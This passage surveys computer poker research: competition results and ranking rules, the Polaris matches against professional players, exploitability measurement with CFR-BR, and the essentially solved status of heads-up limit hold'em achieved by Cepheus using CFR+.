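This kind of adjustment could backfire. In the 2012 limit event, Hyperborean generated new strategies during play to exploit its opponents, but finished only fourth on total bankroll. The Alberta team member who described the event thought Hyperborean's ordinary near-equilibrium strategy would often have done better. He suspected many opponents were close to equilibrium too, leaving little to exploit.

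The 2017 no-limit results show how much a program's placing can depend on the rule used. PokerBot5 won an average of 327 mbb/g against the field of 13, almost as much as the winner, Intermission, which averaged 330. But it finished fifth in the run-off because it lost an average of 209 mbb/g to the four programs that finished above it. Most of its winnings came from opponents that the run-off had already removed.

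### The winners

The table lists heads-up winners from eight years of the competition. In the run-off column, the early limit events ranked programs mainly by matches won, and the 2007 events were called "equilibrium" events.

| Game | Year | Total bankroll | Run-off or matches won | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 2006 | Hyperborean | Hyperborean | |
| Limit | 2007 | Qeqbot | Hyperborean07 | Both from Alberta |
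| Limit | 2008 | GS4-Beta | Hyperborean08 | Top two on total bankroll very close |
| Limit | 2010 | PULPO | Rockhopper | |
| Limit | 2012 | Slumbot | Slumbot | |
| Limit | 2014 | Escabeche | not held | Corrected after a blind-size error; Hyperborean and Feste tied |
| No-limit | 2007 | not held | BluffBot 2.0 | |
| No-limit | 2008 | not held | Hyperborean08 | |
| No-limit | 2010 | Tartanian4 | Hyperborean | |
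| No-limit | 2012 | Little.Rock | Hyperborean | |
| No-limit | 2014 | Tartanian7 | Tartanian7 | Three-way ties behind the winner under both rules |
| No-limit | 2016 | Baby Tartanian8 | Baby Tartanian8 | Run-off result corrected |
| No-limit | 2017 | Intermission | Intermission | Total-bankroll lead over PokerBot5 not significant |

A tie here means the programs' results were too close to separate with statistical confidence. In 2017, Waugh was only about 65% confident that Intermission belonged ahead of PokerBot5 on total bankroll, and playing enough extra hands to settle the order would have cost too much. In the 2014 limit event, the chair had set the wrong size for the blinds, so the final results on the University of Alberta's site, with Escabeche in first place, differ from those he originally announced.

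Published accounts disagree about where Baby Tartanian8 finished in the 2016 no-limit run-off. Spice's *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest* (2016), Carnegie Mellon's announcement that February, puts it third, as do the program's creators, Brown and Sandholm. Lisý and Bowling list it first.

Baby Tartanian8's first place in the 2016 competition is correct. The top four programs had finished so close together that the organisers ran extra matches to separate them. In August, Waugh disclosed in *ACPC 2016* that all the extra matches had used the same sequence of cards, because he had generated 64-bit numbers to start the shuffling and the dealing software expected 32-bit numbers. The extra matches therefore provided much less independent evidence than the same number of independently dealt hands would have, and Waugh put the effective sample size at two. The organisers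 played new matches, which put Baby Tartanian8 first, Slumbot second and Tim Reiff's Act1 third, in a statistically significant order. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* (2016) reported the correction a few days later.

### How to read the standings

Even a statistically solid ranking depends on which programs entered. GS4-Beta won the 2008 limit event on total bankroll with an average of 201 mbb/g, but it lost to each of the four programs that finished directly behind it. Almost 90% of its winnings came from the two weakest entrants, GUS and Dr. Sahbak. Had those two not entered, the same program would have averaged only 33 mbb/g and finished fifth of seven.

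Results can also be circular. In the 2006 main event, Teddy beat BluffBot by 190 mbb/g, BluffBot beat Monash BPP by 527, and Monash BPP beat Teddy by 1,168. These margins are far too large to be luck. Because the results are circular, the ranking of the three depends on the scoring rule. If only these three had entered, Monash BPP would have won on total bankroll, with an average of 320 mbb/g against 169 for BluffBot. In a run-off, Teddy would have been eliminated first, and BluffBot would then have beaten Monash BPP.

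Teddy's loss to Monash BPP also shows how weak some entrants were. A program that folded every hand would have lost only 750 mbb/g.

The standings also lack a fixed baseline, so scores from different years are not comparable. Hyperborean averaged 394 mbb/g in the main event of 2006, while its two limit versions in 2008 averaged 194 and 181. The opponents had changed, so the lower scores don't mean that Alberta's program had become worse. Slumbot finished second in the 2016 no-limit run-off and sixth in 2017, but the rankings alone don't show whether Slumbot declined or the field improved. The field's average score would stay at zero even if every program improved, because every chip that one program wins comes from another.

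### Polaris against Laak and Eslami, 2007

In July 2007, Polaris played heads-up limit hold'em against Phil Laak, a well-known professional, and Ali Eslami, the teammate he chose. They played four sessions in the duplicate format over two days at the AAAI conference. In each session, each man played 500 hands against a separate copy of Polaris, one on stage and the other in a hotel room.

A team won a session if its combined score was more than 25 big blinds ahead. Otherwise, the session was a draw. Each session had 1,000 hands across the two rooms, so a lead of 25 big blinds is 25 mbb/g. This is half the edge a professional aims for, and far too small to rule out luck. In Johanson's experience, the average of the two rooms' results on a duplicate hand has a standard deviation of about 1,800 mbb. That gives a 95% margin of error of about 158 mbb/g for one session, six times the lead needed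 to win it.

Polaris used a different strategy in each session. Alberta's researchers had computed the strategies with CFR, using just 8 or 12 buckets per round. They named each strategy and told the players which one they were facing, so that the players would notice if Polaris used it again. In the third session, Polaris switched between several strategies to look for weaknesses in its opponents.

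The humans won very narrowly. After a draw, a Polaris win and a human win, they took the last session by 57 big blinds. According to scores published by the University of Alberta, they finished the whole match $395 ahead at $10/$20 stakes, which is 39.5 big blinds over 4,000 hands, or about 10 mbb/g. Polaris had been 7 big blinds ahead in the drawn session, so without the draw rule the match would have ended at two sessions each.

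Polaris won only one session, using a strategy that was deliberately not an equilibrium. The researchers had "tilted" it towards aggressive play by adding a bonus to the winner's payoff when they solved the reduced game. Laak and Eslami found it much harder to play against than the near-equilibrium strategy from the first and last sessions, although that strategy used a card abstraction four times as large.

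### The 2008 rematch

A year later, Polaris faced a team of seven heads-up limit specialists organised by the poker training site StoxPoker. Many professionals considered one of them, Matt Hawrilenko, the best heads-up limit player in the world. The format was the same, but with six sessions totalling 6,000 hands. The team played two sessions online and four in Las Vegas during the World Series of Poker.

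Polaris now chose among five strategies during play, one near equilibrium and four tilted in different ways. It used the hands already played to estimate how well each strategy would do against its current opponent. The largest strategies had 266 million information sets, twice as many as the largest it used in 2007.

Hawrilenko and IJay Palansky won the first online session by 25.5 big blinds, the smallest possible winning margin, according to the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition*. With two sessions left, Polaris had one win, two losses and a draw. It won both of those sessions and finished with three wins, two losses and a draw. Overall it won 195 big blinds, or 32.5 mbb/g.

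The session against Mark Newhouse and Palansky shows why the organisers used a duplicate format. Newhouse won 251.5 big blinds, while Palansky, playing the cards Polaris held against Newhouse, lost 307.5. Either result alone would have suggested a lopsided match, but together they gave Polaris a win of 56 big blinds.

### How much of the results was luck

Duplicate play still left a lot of luck in both matches. None of the ten sessions had a statistically significant result when judged by money alone. For each match as a whole, Johanson's standard deviations imply a 95% margin of error of about 78 mbb/g in 2007 and 67 mbb/g in 2008, much larger than Polaris's final scores, a loss of 10 mbb/g and a win of 32.5 mbb/g.

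Johanson later reanalysed the hands with two corrections. The first, DIVAT, compares the players' betting with what a fixed reference strategy would have done with the same cards, so that a player gets less credit for having the better hand. The second, imaginary observations, relies on the researchers knowing Polaris's complete strategy. For each hand, it considers the other private cards with which Polaris might have made the same bets and calculates what Polaris would have won with them. The estimate is the average over these possible hands, weighted by how likely Polaris was to play each of them that way.

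Neither correction favours either side on average. Together they reduced the standard deviation to between 560 and 770 mbb, which improves precision about as much as playing eight times as many hands.

The table gives both results from Polaris's side, in mbb/g. An asterisk marks an estimate that is significantly above zero in a one-sided test at 95% confidence.

| Session | Opponents | Money result | Official outcome | Corrected estimate |
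|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, first | Laak, Eslami | +7 | Draw | +47* |
| 2007, second | Laak, Eslami | +92.5 | Polaris | +62* |
| 2007, third | Laak, Eslami | −82 | Humans | +32 |
| 2007, fourth | Laak, Eslami | −57 | Humans | +65* |
| 2008, online 1 | Hawrilenko, Palansky | −25.5 | Humans | none |
| 2008, online 2 | Grudzien, Hendon | +120 | Polaris | +63* |
| 2008, live 1 | Grudzien, Hendon | +5 | Draw | −4 |
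| 2008, live 2 | McRoberts, Acosta | −50 | Humans | +32 |
| 2008, live 3 | Newhouse, Palansky | +56 | Polaris | +88* |
| 2008, live 4 | Hawrilenko, Palansky | +89.5 | Polaris | +127* |

The estimates for 2007 are positive in all four sessions, including the two that Polaris lost. They average about 51 mbb/g, with a margin of error of about 27. Bad luck therefore lowered Polaris's result by around 60 mbb/g, turning a win at a good professional's rate into a narrow loss.

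A technical error destroyed the record of which strategies Polaris used in the first online session of 2008, so Johanson could not apply the full correction to that session. In the other five sessions, Polaris won 44 mbb/g before the correction and 61 after it, again with a margin of about 27. Polaris seems to have been slightly unlucky in 2008 too, so luck doesn't explain its victory.

Johanson helped to build Polaris, but his estimates use a stronger method than the official scores. They suggest that Polaris was already better than Laak and Eslami in 2007, a year before its first official win over professionals. They don't show how much Polaris improved between the two matches, because the corrected results differ by only about 10 mbb/g, well within the margin of error, and the 2008 opponents were probably stronger.

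## Measuring how much a limit program can lose

Even with Johanson's corrections, the match results compare Polaris only with the professionals who played it. A stronger opponent might have won far more, and until 2011 nobody could calculate how much. The standard method visits every state of the game once. Johanson and colleagues put the number of states in limit hold'em at 9.17 × 10¹⁷ (Johanson's later count was about a third of that). On the first figure, the standard method would take about ten years at three billion states per second, whereas their own method took just over a day.

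### Four ways to speed up the calculation

To find the best response to a fixed strategy, a program works backwards from the possible endings of the game. At each ending, it adds up the responder's results against every hand the opponent could hold, weighted by how likely the opponent is to reach that ending with that hand. At the responder's decisions, it keeps the action with the highest value. Everywhere else, it adds up the values of the branches.

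The standard method follows one of the responder's private hands at a time and looks up the opponent's strategy again for each. Most of these lookups are unnecessary because the opponent can't see the responder's cards, so the opponent's probabilities are the same whatever the responder holds. Johanson and colleagues therefore followed only the bets and the public cards, and dealt with all private hands together. Their program passes a list down the tree with one probability for each hand the opponent could hold, and passes a list back up with one value for each of the responder's hands.

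A small example is the cautious player from Kuhn's three-card game, who bets or calls only with the king. One pass through the betting branch gives the value of betting with each of the first player's three cards, and one pass through the checking branch gives the value of checking with each. Each of the six deals has a probability of 1/6.

| First player's card | Value of betting | Value of checking | Best response |
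|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/6 | −2/6 | bet |
| Queen | −1/6 | 0 | check |
| King | +2/6 | +2/6 | either |

The best values add up to −1/6 + 0 + 2/6 = 1/6 of a chip, the same loss as before. In hold'em, a player can have 1,326 private hands, so the program can replace up to 1,326 lookups with one. This matters when a strategy takes up many gigabytes and is stored on disk. Johanson and colleagues estimated that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

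The second improvement speeds up the showdown calculation. With five public cards, each player can hold any of 1,081 hands from the other 47 cards, and comparing every pair of hands takes more than a million steps. The program instead sorts the hands by strength and goes through them from weakest to strongest, keeping running totals of how likely the opponent is to hold a weaker, equal or stronger hand. These totals need only a small adjustment from one hand to the next. The program also sorts only once for each set of public cards, however many betting sequences end there.

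The two players can't hold the same card, so the totals need a correction. The program subtracts all opposing hands that contain the responder's first card, then all those that contain the second. It has now subtracted the hand with both cards twice, so it adds that hand back once. If all hands were equally likely, this would leave 1,081 − 46 − 46 + 1 = 990 hands, the number of two-card hands in the remaining 45 cards. This method ran 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair of hands.

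Third, the program merges situations that differ only in the names of the suits, which reduces the 22,100 possible flops to 1,755. It works through one flop of each kind and multiplies the result by the number of flops of that kind. Over the whole hand, this makes the tree 21.5 times smaller, provided that the strategy under test also treats equivalent suits alike.

Finally, the work splits easily between processors. Seven betting sequences lead to a flop, so there are 7 × 1,755 = 12,285 separate problems for each seat and 24,570 in total. Each took about four and a half minutes, so a single processor would have needed 76 days for all of them. With 72 processors, the calculation finished in just over a day.

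### The first measurements

Johanson and colleagues used ten years of processor time to measure the exploitability of more than three dozen strategies. Among the very simple strategies included as baselines, always folding is exploitable for 750 mbb/g, always calling for 1,163 and always raising for 3,698. The figure for always raising matched one that a poker forum user had worked out in 2007.

Some entrants in the 2010 competition also agreed to have their programs measured. The table lists the programs' exploitability, their results against Rockhopper (the run-off winner), and the placings published by the University of Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (CPRG, 2010). All results are in mbb/g.

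| Program | Exploitability | Result against Rockhopper | Placing in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, run-off version | 135 | −3 ± 2 | third, run-off |
| Hyperborean, bankroll version | 141 | −1 ± 4 | second, total bankroll |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 | second, run-off |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – | first, run-off |
| GS6 | 318 | −37 ± 6 | outside the top three |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 | first, total bankroll |
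| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 | outside the top three |

Both winners were more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean. PULPO's programmer had not tried to approximate an equilibrium. PULPO always took the same action in a given situation, which gave a perfect opponent a lot to exploit but helped it win more from weak ones. GS6 was 81 mbb/g less exploitable than PULPO, but Johanson reports that it lost to PULPO by 32 mbb/g. GS6 also did much worse than PULPO against both Rockhopper and Hyperborean.

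The two measures agreed better in 2012, when Johanson measured the exploitability of four more entrants. Slumbot won both limit events and was the least exploitable of the four at 91 mbb/g, followed by Hyperborean at 106. But ZBot and Littlerock lost to Slumbot by about the same amount, 21 and 18 mbb/g, even though ZBot's exploitability was 249 mbb/g and Littlerock's was by then 324.

The five strategies that Polaris used in its 2008 victory were exploitable for between 227 and 264 mbb/g, more than four times the win rate a professional aims for. Johanson called Polaris "shockingly exploitable by human standards". Surprisingly, the aggressive "tilted" strategies were slightly less exploitable than comparable strategies without the tilt. The same effect appeared in later tests with a smaller abstraction, where a 7% bonus for the winner reduced exploitability from 267 to 261 mbb/g. Johanson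 and colleagues suggested that the tilt might hide some of the errors that come from grouping hands.

### When a finer abstraction is worse

Solving a finer abstraction of a game can produce a more exploitable strategy, a result called an abstraction pathology. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed this with Leduc hold'em. Researchers had assumed that finer abstractions would produce less exploitable strategies, and the competition seemed to support this, since the team that solved the largest reduced game usually won.

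In Leduc hold'em, each player has one private card, a jack, queen or king, and can pair it with a single public card. Waugh and colleagues solved a reduced game in which the players knew their private card but learned only whether the public card paired it. The resulting strategy for the first player was exploitable for 360 thousandths of a bet per hand in the real game. When they also stopped both players from telling a jack from a queen, exploitability fell to 272. Even the least exploitable equilibrium of the first reduced game was exploitable for 358, so the solver's equilibrium was not an unusually bad one.

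Allowing more bet sizes also made strategies more exploitable in a no-limit version of Leduc. A strategy from a game where players could bet only all their chips was exploitable for 238 thousandths of a bet. When both players could also bet the size of the pot, this rose to 373 thousandths.

Waugh and colleagues used a much simpler game to explain how this can happen. One player chooses row A or B, the other chooses a column, and the number where they meet is the amount the row player wins.

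| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player should choose B eight times in nine, which wins at least 5.33 on average. If a reduced game leaves out columns c and d, every strategy that chooses B at least 5/8 of the time is an equilibrium of the reduced game. These strategies include the full game's equilibrium, and all of them win at least 3.75 in the full game.

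When column c is added to the reduced game, the row player moves towards A and chooses B only 6/11 of the time, because c does better against B than against A. But the reduced game still lacks column d, which does well against A. In the full game, the column player could use d to hold the row player to 3.27, less than any equilibrium from the coarser game would allow. Adding c therefore makes the reduced game more accurate but its solution worse.

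Giving a player more options can also make it more exploitable, because the solver may use them to exploit weaknesses that only the restricted opponent has. In Leduc, an unrestricted player trained against a restricted opponent was exploitable for 491 thousandths of a bet. A player that knew nothing about its private card until the public card appeared, but trained against an unrestricted opponent, was exploitable for 219 thousandths.

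Waugh and colleagues proved that if the opponent in the reduced game has no restrictions, pathologies can't occur, so a finer abstraction for the player can never increase exploitability. But they thought a game with even one unrestricted player would usually be too large to solve, and they expected pathologies to be common in hold'em as well.

The 2011 measurements didn't support that expectation. When Johanson and colleagues split each of five or six buckets in two, exploitability fell slightly. It also fell as they increased the number of buckets under four different methods of grouping hands. Alberta's programs had also become less exploitable from 2007 to 2010. These tests covered only the kinds of abstraction researchers were using, so they don't rule out pathologies in hold'em, but larger abstractions had been a reasonable choice.

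### Overfitting

As CFR runs, its strategy gets steadily closer to an equilibrium of the reduced game, but the same measurements showed that its exploitability in the real game falls quickly at first and then slowly rises. Johanson and colleagues compared this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. A CFR strategy trains only against an opponent that groups hands in the same way, so it can learn to rely on that opponent's inability to tell hands in the same group apart.

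In *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (2012), Johanson, Bard and colleagues measured how more computing changed a strategy's exploitability in real hold'em. One test used a ten-bucket game with 57 million information sets, the same size as the largest in the 2007 CFR paper. After about 45 minutes on a 48-core computer, the strategy was exploitable for 277 mbb/g, and more computing raised this to 305. In a second game of similar size, players forgot their earlier buckets, which made room for 9,000 buckets in each round after the first. Exploitability in that test rose from 241 to 289 mbb/g.

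### How CFR-BR works

The solution was to train the restricted player against an unrestricted opponent, the one case that Waugh and colleagues had proved safe. An equilibrium of this game gives the restricted player the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction can express. But in limit hold'em, ordinary CFR with an unrestricted opponent would need 140 terabytes of memory.

CFR-BR, the algorithm in the 2012 paper, avoids this problem by replacing most of the opponent's CFR strategy with a best response. The proof that CFR leads to an equilibrium requires low regret from both players, but they don't both have to use CFR. A player who always has a best response to the other's current strategy never has positive regret, since no other strategy could have done better. The program also doesn't need to store regrets for a best response, and can recalculate the response when needed.

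A full best response still takes 76 days of processor time, far too long for every iteration. CFR-BR therefore divides the game into a "trunk", usually the first two betting rounds, and the many subgames that follow. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw the flop and the turn at random.
2. Compute the opponent's best response in the subgame after those cards, treating every hand separately.
3. Update the restricted player's regrets in that subgame.
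4. Use the resulting values to update both players' regrets in the trunk, where the opponent also uses CFR.
5. Discard the best response.

With a two-round trunk, the unrestricted opponent takes up about 1.1 gigabytes of memory on a 48-core machine. Starting the subgames at the flop would raise that to 57 gigabytes, because each best response would cover three rounds.

Johanson and colleagues first tested CFR-BR on a two-round version of hold'em that was small enough to solve with an unrestricted opponent. Using five buckets per round, ordinary CFR produced a strategy exploitable for 144 mbb/g. CFR against an unrestricted opponent brought this down to 81, and CFR-BR reached the same figure. They then turned to limit hold'em, with these results in mbb/g:

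| Reduced game | Information sets | CFR | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten buckets per round | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 buckets per round, earlier buckets forgotten | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
| Hyperborean's 2011 abstraction | 5.8 billion | 104 | 41 |

Much of the exploitability of earlier programs therefore came from how researchers solved their reduced games, rather than from the abstractions. The 9,000-bucket strategy was less exploitable than Hyperborean's 2011 strategy, although its reduced game was a hundred times smaller. With only two buckets per round, CFR-BR produced a strategy that fits on a floppy disk and is exploitable for 218 mbb/g, less than any of the strategies Polaris used against professionals in 2008.

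Despite this improvement, the CFR-BR strategies lost by between 17 and 26 mbb/g to ordinary CFR strategies from the same abstractions. They also lost to Hyperborean's 2011 program by more than the ordinary strategies did. An equilibrium of the reduced game can't lose on average to any strategy with the same abstraction, including one from CFR-BR. A CFR-BR strategy is built to limit losses against an opponent who distinguishes every hand, so it gives up some winnings against opponents who don't.

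### Is the worst case the right measure?

These losses make it doubtful that programmers should aim for low exploitability, especially as real opponents don't know a program's complete strategy. In their best session against Polaris in 2008, the professionals won 50 mbb/g, less than a quarter of what a best response would have won. Davis, Burch and Bowling object in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* that exploitability doesn't capture how likely the worst case is in practice. They propose measuring a strategy against opponents who respond to it in a specified, not necessarily perfect, way.

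Yet an opponent may not need the whole strategy to exploit some of its weaknesses. Between 2007 and 2009, Alberta's programs played on a poker website for play money, and Polaris won between 120 and 155 mbb/g. Using a million recorded hands, the researchers built a counter-strategy against the site's human players that won 341 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 59. Johanson warns that this comparison was not a controlled experiment, because the two programs may have faced different people. But a program that never changes its strategy would be an easier target for this method than a crowd of people, if someone could record enough hands.

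Unlike competition standings, exploitability also has a fixed zero point. It is the only absolute scale available for these programs, and researchers can use it to compare programs from different years directly and to see how far each is from perfect play. But the exact calculation works only for fixed strategies, and no-limit hold'em is too large for it. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues instead train a program to find an approximate best response in such large games.

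Alberta's researchers wanted a limit hold'em strategy that was exploitable for no more than 1 mbb/g, which they considered close enough to perfect to call the game solved. In 2012 they ran CFR-BR on 1,024 processor cores with about two terabytes of memory, grouping hands only on the river, into more than two million buckets. The resulting strategy was still exploitable for 26.6 mbb/g, and Johanson concluded that their abstraction methods could not reach the target with a reduced game of that size.

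## Cepheus and the solving of heads-up limit hold'em

After CFR-BR fell short of the 1 mbb/g target in 2012, Alberta's researchers stopped grouping different hands together and set out to solve the full game of heads-up limit hold'em. In January 2015, Bowling and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had solved it. A best response to their program, Cepheus, wins less than 1 mbb/g. They described this as the first solution of a nontrivial game with hidden information that people play competitively, where "nontrivial" meant that nobody could solve the game without a computer. In 1997, Koller and Pfeffer had written that researchers were nowhere close to solving full-scale poker and probably never would.

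### What "solved" means

Bowling and colleagues started from three definitions in a 1994 thesis by Allis. A game is ultra-weakly solved when the result of perfect play from the starting position is known. It is weakly solved when a strategy is also known for each player that achieves at least this result with reasonable computing resources. It is strongly solved when such strategies are known for every legal position, including those that arise only after a mistake. In Kuhn's three-card game, knowing that the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand is an ultra-weak solution, and a pair of equilibrium strategies is a weak one.

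The strong sense of "solved" doesn't carry over to poker, because a position in the middle of a hand has no single value. Suppose the second player in Kuhn's game holds the queen and faces a bet. If the first player bets only kings, the second player should fold and lose one chip. If the first player bets the jack and the king equally often, calling breaks even. So the position is worth −1 or 0 chips, depending on the first player's strategy, which the second player can't see.

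Cepheus is an approximate weak solution. A game of checkers ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but the value of poker is an average number of chips, and an algorithm like CFR only gets closer and closer to it. Bowling and colleagues therefore needed a cut-off, and called a game "essentially" solved if a person playing for a lifetime could not show, with 95% confidence, that the strategy falls short of an exact solution.

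Their imagined opponent plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and always follows the best response without a single error. That comes to

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

A single hand has a standard deviation of about 5,000 mbb, so the average over a lifetime of 61,320,000 hands has a standard deviation of 5,000 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.64 mbb/g. A normally distributed result falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value one time in 20, which here is 1.64 × 0.64 ≈ 1.05 mbb/g. If a strategy is exploitable for less than 1.05 mbb/g, the perfect opponent has at least a one-in-20 chance of finishing a lifetime behind. Bowling and colleagues rounded the threshold to 1 mbb/g.

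### From CFR to CFR+

Even with equivalent suits merged, the full game was about a thousand times larger than any game with hidden information that researchers had solved before. Past experience suggested that CFR would need at least a thousand times more computation.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) credits the discovery of CFR+ to Oskari Tammelin, a "hobbyist scientist". In *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, Tammelin (2014) reported that CFR+ was typically at least ten times faster than earlier algorithms. He then joined the Alberta researchers to solve limit hold'em. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) lists four differences between CFR+ and CFR.

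| | CFR | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|
| Negative regret totals | kept | reset to zero |
| Part of the tree updated in each iteration | often a random sample | all of it |
| Order of updates | both players at once | one player, then the other |
| Average strategy | every iteration counts equally | iteration *t* has weight *t* |

The first change matters most. Let *r*ₜ(*I*, *a*) be the regret for action *a* at information set *I* in iteration *t* alone. CFR adds it to a running total and ignores the action while that total is negative. CFR+ instead stores

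*Q*ₜ(*I*, *a*) = max(*Q*ₜ₋₁(*I*, *a*) + *r*ₜ(*I*, *a*), 0)

and plays each action in proportion to its *Q*. This rule is called regret matching+.

Suppose a player has two actions, A and B. A did badly in early iterations and has a regret total of −10, while B's total is 4. Then the opponent's strategy changes, making A worth one chip more than B from then on. CFR+ has stored A's total as 0 instead of −10, so it starts playing A after one good iteration.

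| Iterations since the change | CFR: total for A | CFR: A played | CFR+: total for A | CFR+: A played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −9 | 0% | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | −6 | 0% | 3.1 | 50% |
| 9 | −1 | 0% | 4.7 | 100% |
| 11 | +1 | 20% | 4.7 | 100% |

CFR+ switches to A completely before CFR plays it at all. This happens constantly in a large game, because both players' strategies change in every iteration and an action that was bad against the opponent's early strategy may be right against a later one.

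Forgetting negative regret preserves the theoretical guarantee. *Q* is never smaller than the true regret total, because resetting a negative total to zero can only raise it. Tammelin and colleagues show that the sum of the squared *Q* values at a decision grows by at most *A* · *L*² per iteration, where *A* is the number of actions and *L* is the largest possible difference between their values. After *T* iterations, no total can exceed *L* · √(*A* · *T*), the same bound as for ordinary regret matching.

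Regret matching+ also has a guarantee that the older rule lacks. Ordinary regret compares a player with the best single action in hindsight, while tracking regret, a stricter standard, uses a plan that may switch actions a few times. Against a plan that uses up to *k* actions in turn, regret matching+ has a total regret of at most *k* · *L* · √(*A* · *T*), so the average still shrinks towards zero. Under the older rule, the average may not shrink even when the plan switches only once, as in the example with A and B.

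These bounds explain little of CFR+'s speed in practice. In one test, Tammelin and colleagues used a version of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, with uneven payoffs. CFR needed 3,539 iterations to bring exploitability down to 0.001, and CFR+ needed 343. In random games with 1,000 options per player, the numbers were 510 and 83. The difference grew at higher precision. CFR+ reached 0.0001 after 331 iterations, while CFR had not reached it after 10,000.

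Giving later iterations more weight improves the average strategy further, but the same weighting makes ordinary CFR worse. Cepheus used the current strategy from the last iteration instead of the average. The researchers had no proof that this strategy would approach an equilibrium, but they saw it do so in tests and could calculate its exploitability exactly before relying on it.

### The computation

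CFR's totals for regret and for the average strategy would have needed 262 terabytes in the full game at four bytes per number. Using the current strategy instead of the average made the second total unnecessary, and compression reduced the regrets about 13-fold, so the final computation used 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

To compress the regrets, the program first scaled each one and truncated it to an integer, which discarded precision that wasn't needed to reach the target. It then sorted the public cards and private hands so that similar situations were adjacent. It predicted each value from earlier ones and stored only the prediction errors, which were mostly small and compressed well.

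Tammelin and colleagues tested 11 scaling factors for rounding on Rhode Island hold'em. Four rounded so coarsely that CFR+ failed to reach 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations. Coarse rounding could also end up using more memory, because large regrets have more time to build up when the calculation is slower.

CFR+ updates the whole tree, which suits compressed storage on disk. It changes every number in a block of data, so it can read each block from disk once, update it and write it back. A sampling algorithm jumps between random places in the tree and would have to unpack a whole block to change a few numbers. Bowling and colleagues attribute about 5% of the total time to using disks.

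The Cepheus team divided the game after the second betting round. There are 63 betting sequences that lead to the turn and 1,755 strategically different flops, which gives 110,565 subgames. One computer handled the first two rounds, and 199 others handled about 556 subgames each. In every iteration, the first computer sent out the probabilities of reaching each subgame with each private hand. The others updated their subgames and sent back the values of those hands, which the first computer used to update the early rounds. This exchange used only about two gigabytes of network traffic per iteration.

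Each of the 200 computers had 24 processor cores, and an iteration took 61 minutes on average. The researchers ran 1,579 iterations in 68.5 days, which would have taken a single core about 900 years. For part of that time they also computed an average strategy, but they discarded it because it was more exploitable than the current one.

### The result

The final strategy is exploitable for 0.986 mbb/g, just under the threshold. The same calculation bounds the value of the game to the dealer. As the dealer, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g against any opponent, so perfect play must be worth at least that much. In the other seat, it loses at most 89.7 mbb/g, so perfect play by the dealer can't be worth more. The bounds are about 2 mbb/g apart because Cepheus falls short of perfect play by an average of 0.986 mbb/g in each seat. The bounds prove what players had long believed, that the dealer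 has the advantage.

Players had also argued about whether the dealer should ever "limp", which means calling as the first action instead of raising. The usual objection is that limping gives up the chance to make the opponent fold immediately. Cepheus limps only 0.06% of the time overall, and never more than 0.5% of the time with any particular hand.

When re-raised before the flop, Cepheus as the dealer almost never "caps" the betting, which means making the last raise the rules allow. Some strong human players cap with a wide range of hands. Cepheus caps less than 0.01% of the time with a pair of aces, the strongest starting hand, and most often with a pair of twos, at 0.06%. This is likely because calling with every good hand keeps the opponent from learning which ones are strong.

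As the non-dealer, Cepheus plays more hands than most people and re-raises much more often with small pairs such as threes and fours. Bowling and colleagues made these comparisons with Bryce Paradis, a former heads-up limit hold'em professional.

### Play against the public

After the announcement, the researchers let anyone play Cepheus on a website in matches of 100 hands. Bowling and colleagues published the results in a longer version of their paper in 2017. Over two years, visitors using 39,564 usernames played 3,564,094 hands, and Cepheus won 169.9 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 5.2.

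Cepheus's average result is a poor guide to how it does against good players. Most visitors never finished a match, and the average match lasted only 36 hands. Picking out the visitors with the best results wouldn't help, because many of them would have been lucky. People may also stop when they are losing and carry on when they are ahead.

Bowling and colleagues therefore kept only the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, which left 1,765,656 hands. They split each player's hands into two halves, assigning alternate pairs of hands to each half so that both had equal numbers of hands in each seat. They used the first half only to rank the players and divide them into five equal groups, and the second half to measure how each group did. A player who reached the top group through luck in the ranking hands was no more likely than anyone else to be lucky in the test hands.

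| Group by ranking hands | Cepheus's winnings in the test hands (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 225 |
| Second | 195 |
| Third | 119 |
| Fourth | 106 |
| Highest fifth | 87 |

Cepheus won steadily less from higher-ranked groups, so the ranking did reflect skill. If the groups played similar numbers of hands, each figure has a margin of error of about 23 mbb/g, too large to separate the top two groups with confidence. But 87 mbb/g is clearly more than the 50 that a professional aims to win from weaker opponents, and more than Cepheus won from any of Alberta's older programs. The visitors chose their own usernames, so the number of professionals in the top group is unknown.

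### Objections to the claim

One objection is that an approximate solution should not count as a solution. The lifetime test is more lenient than it sounds. Over 61 million hands, a perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds from Cepheus, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. That opponent would finish ahead in roughly 94 of 100 lifetimes, and in almost half of them the lead would be large enough to pass a one-sided test at 95% confidence. The threshold means only that no such player could count on a conclusive result.

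The objection matters little in practice. No human can play the best response for 70 years, and a loss of 0.986 mbb/g is one fiftieth of a professional's target win rate. More computation could reduce the loss further. The objection does mean that the claim needs the word "essentially" and that the exact value of the game is still unknown.

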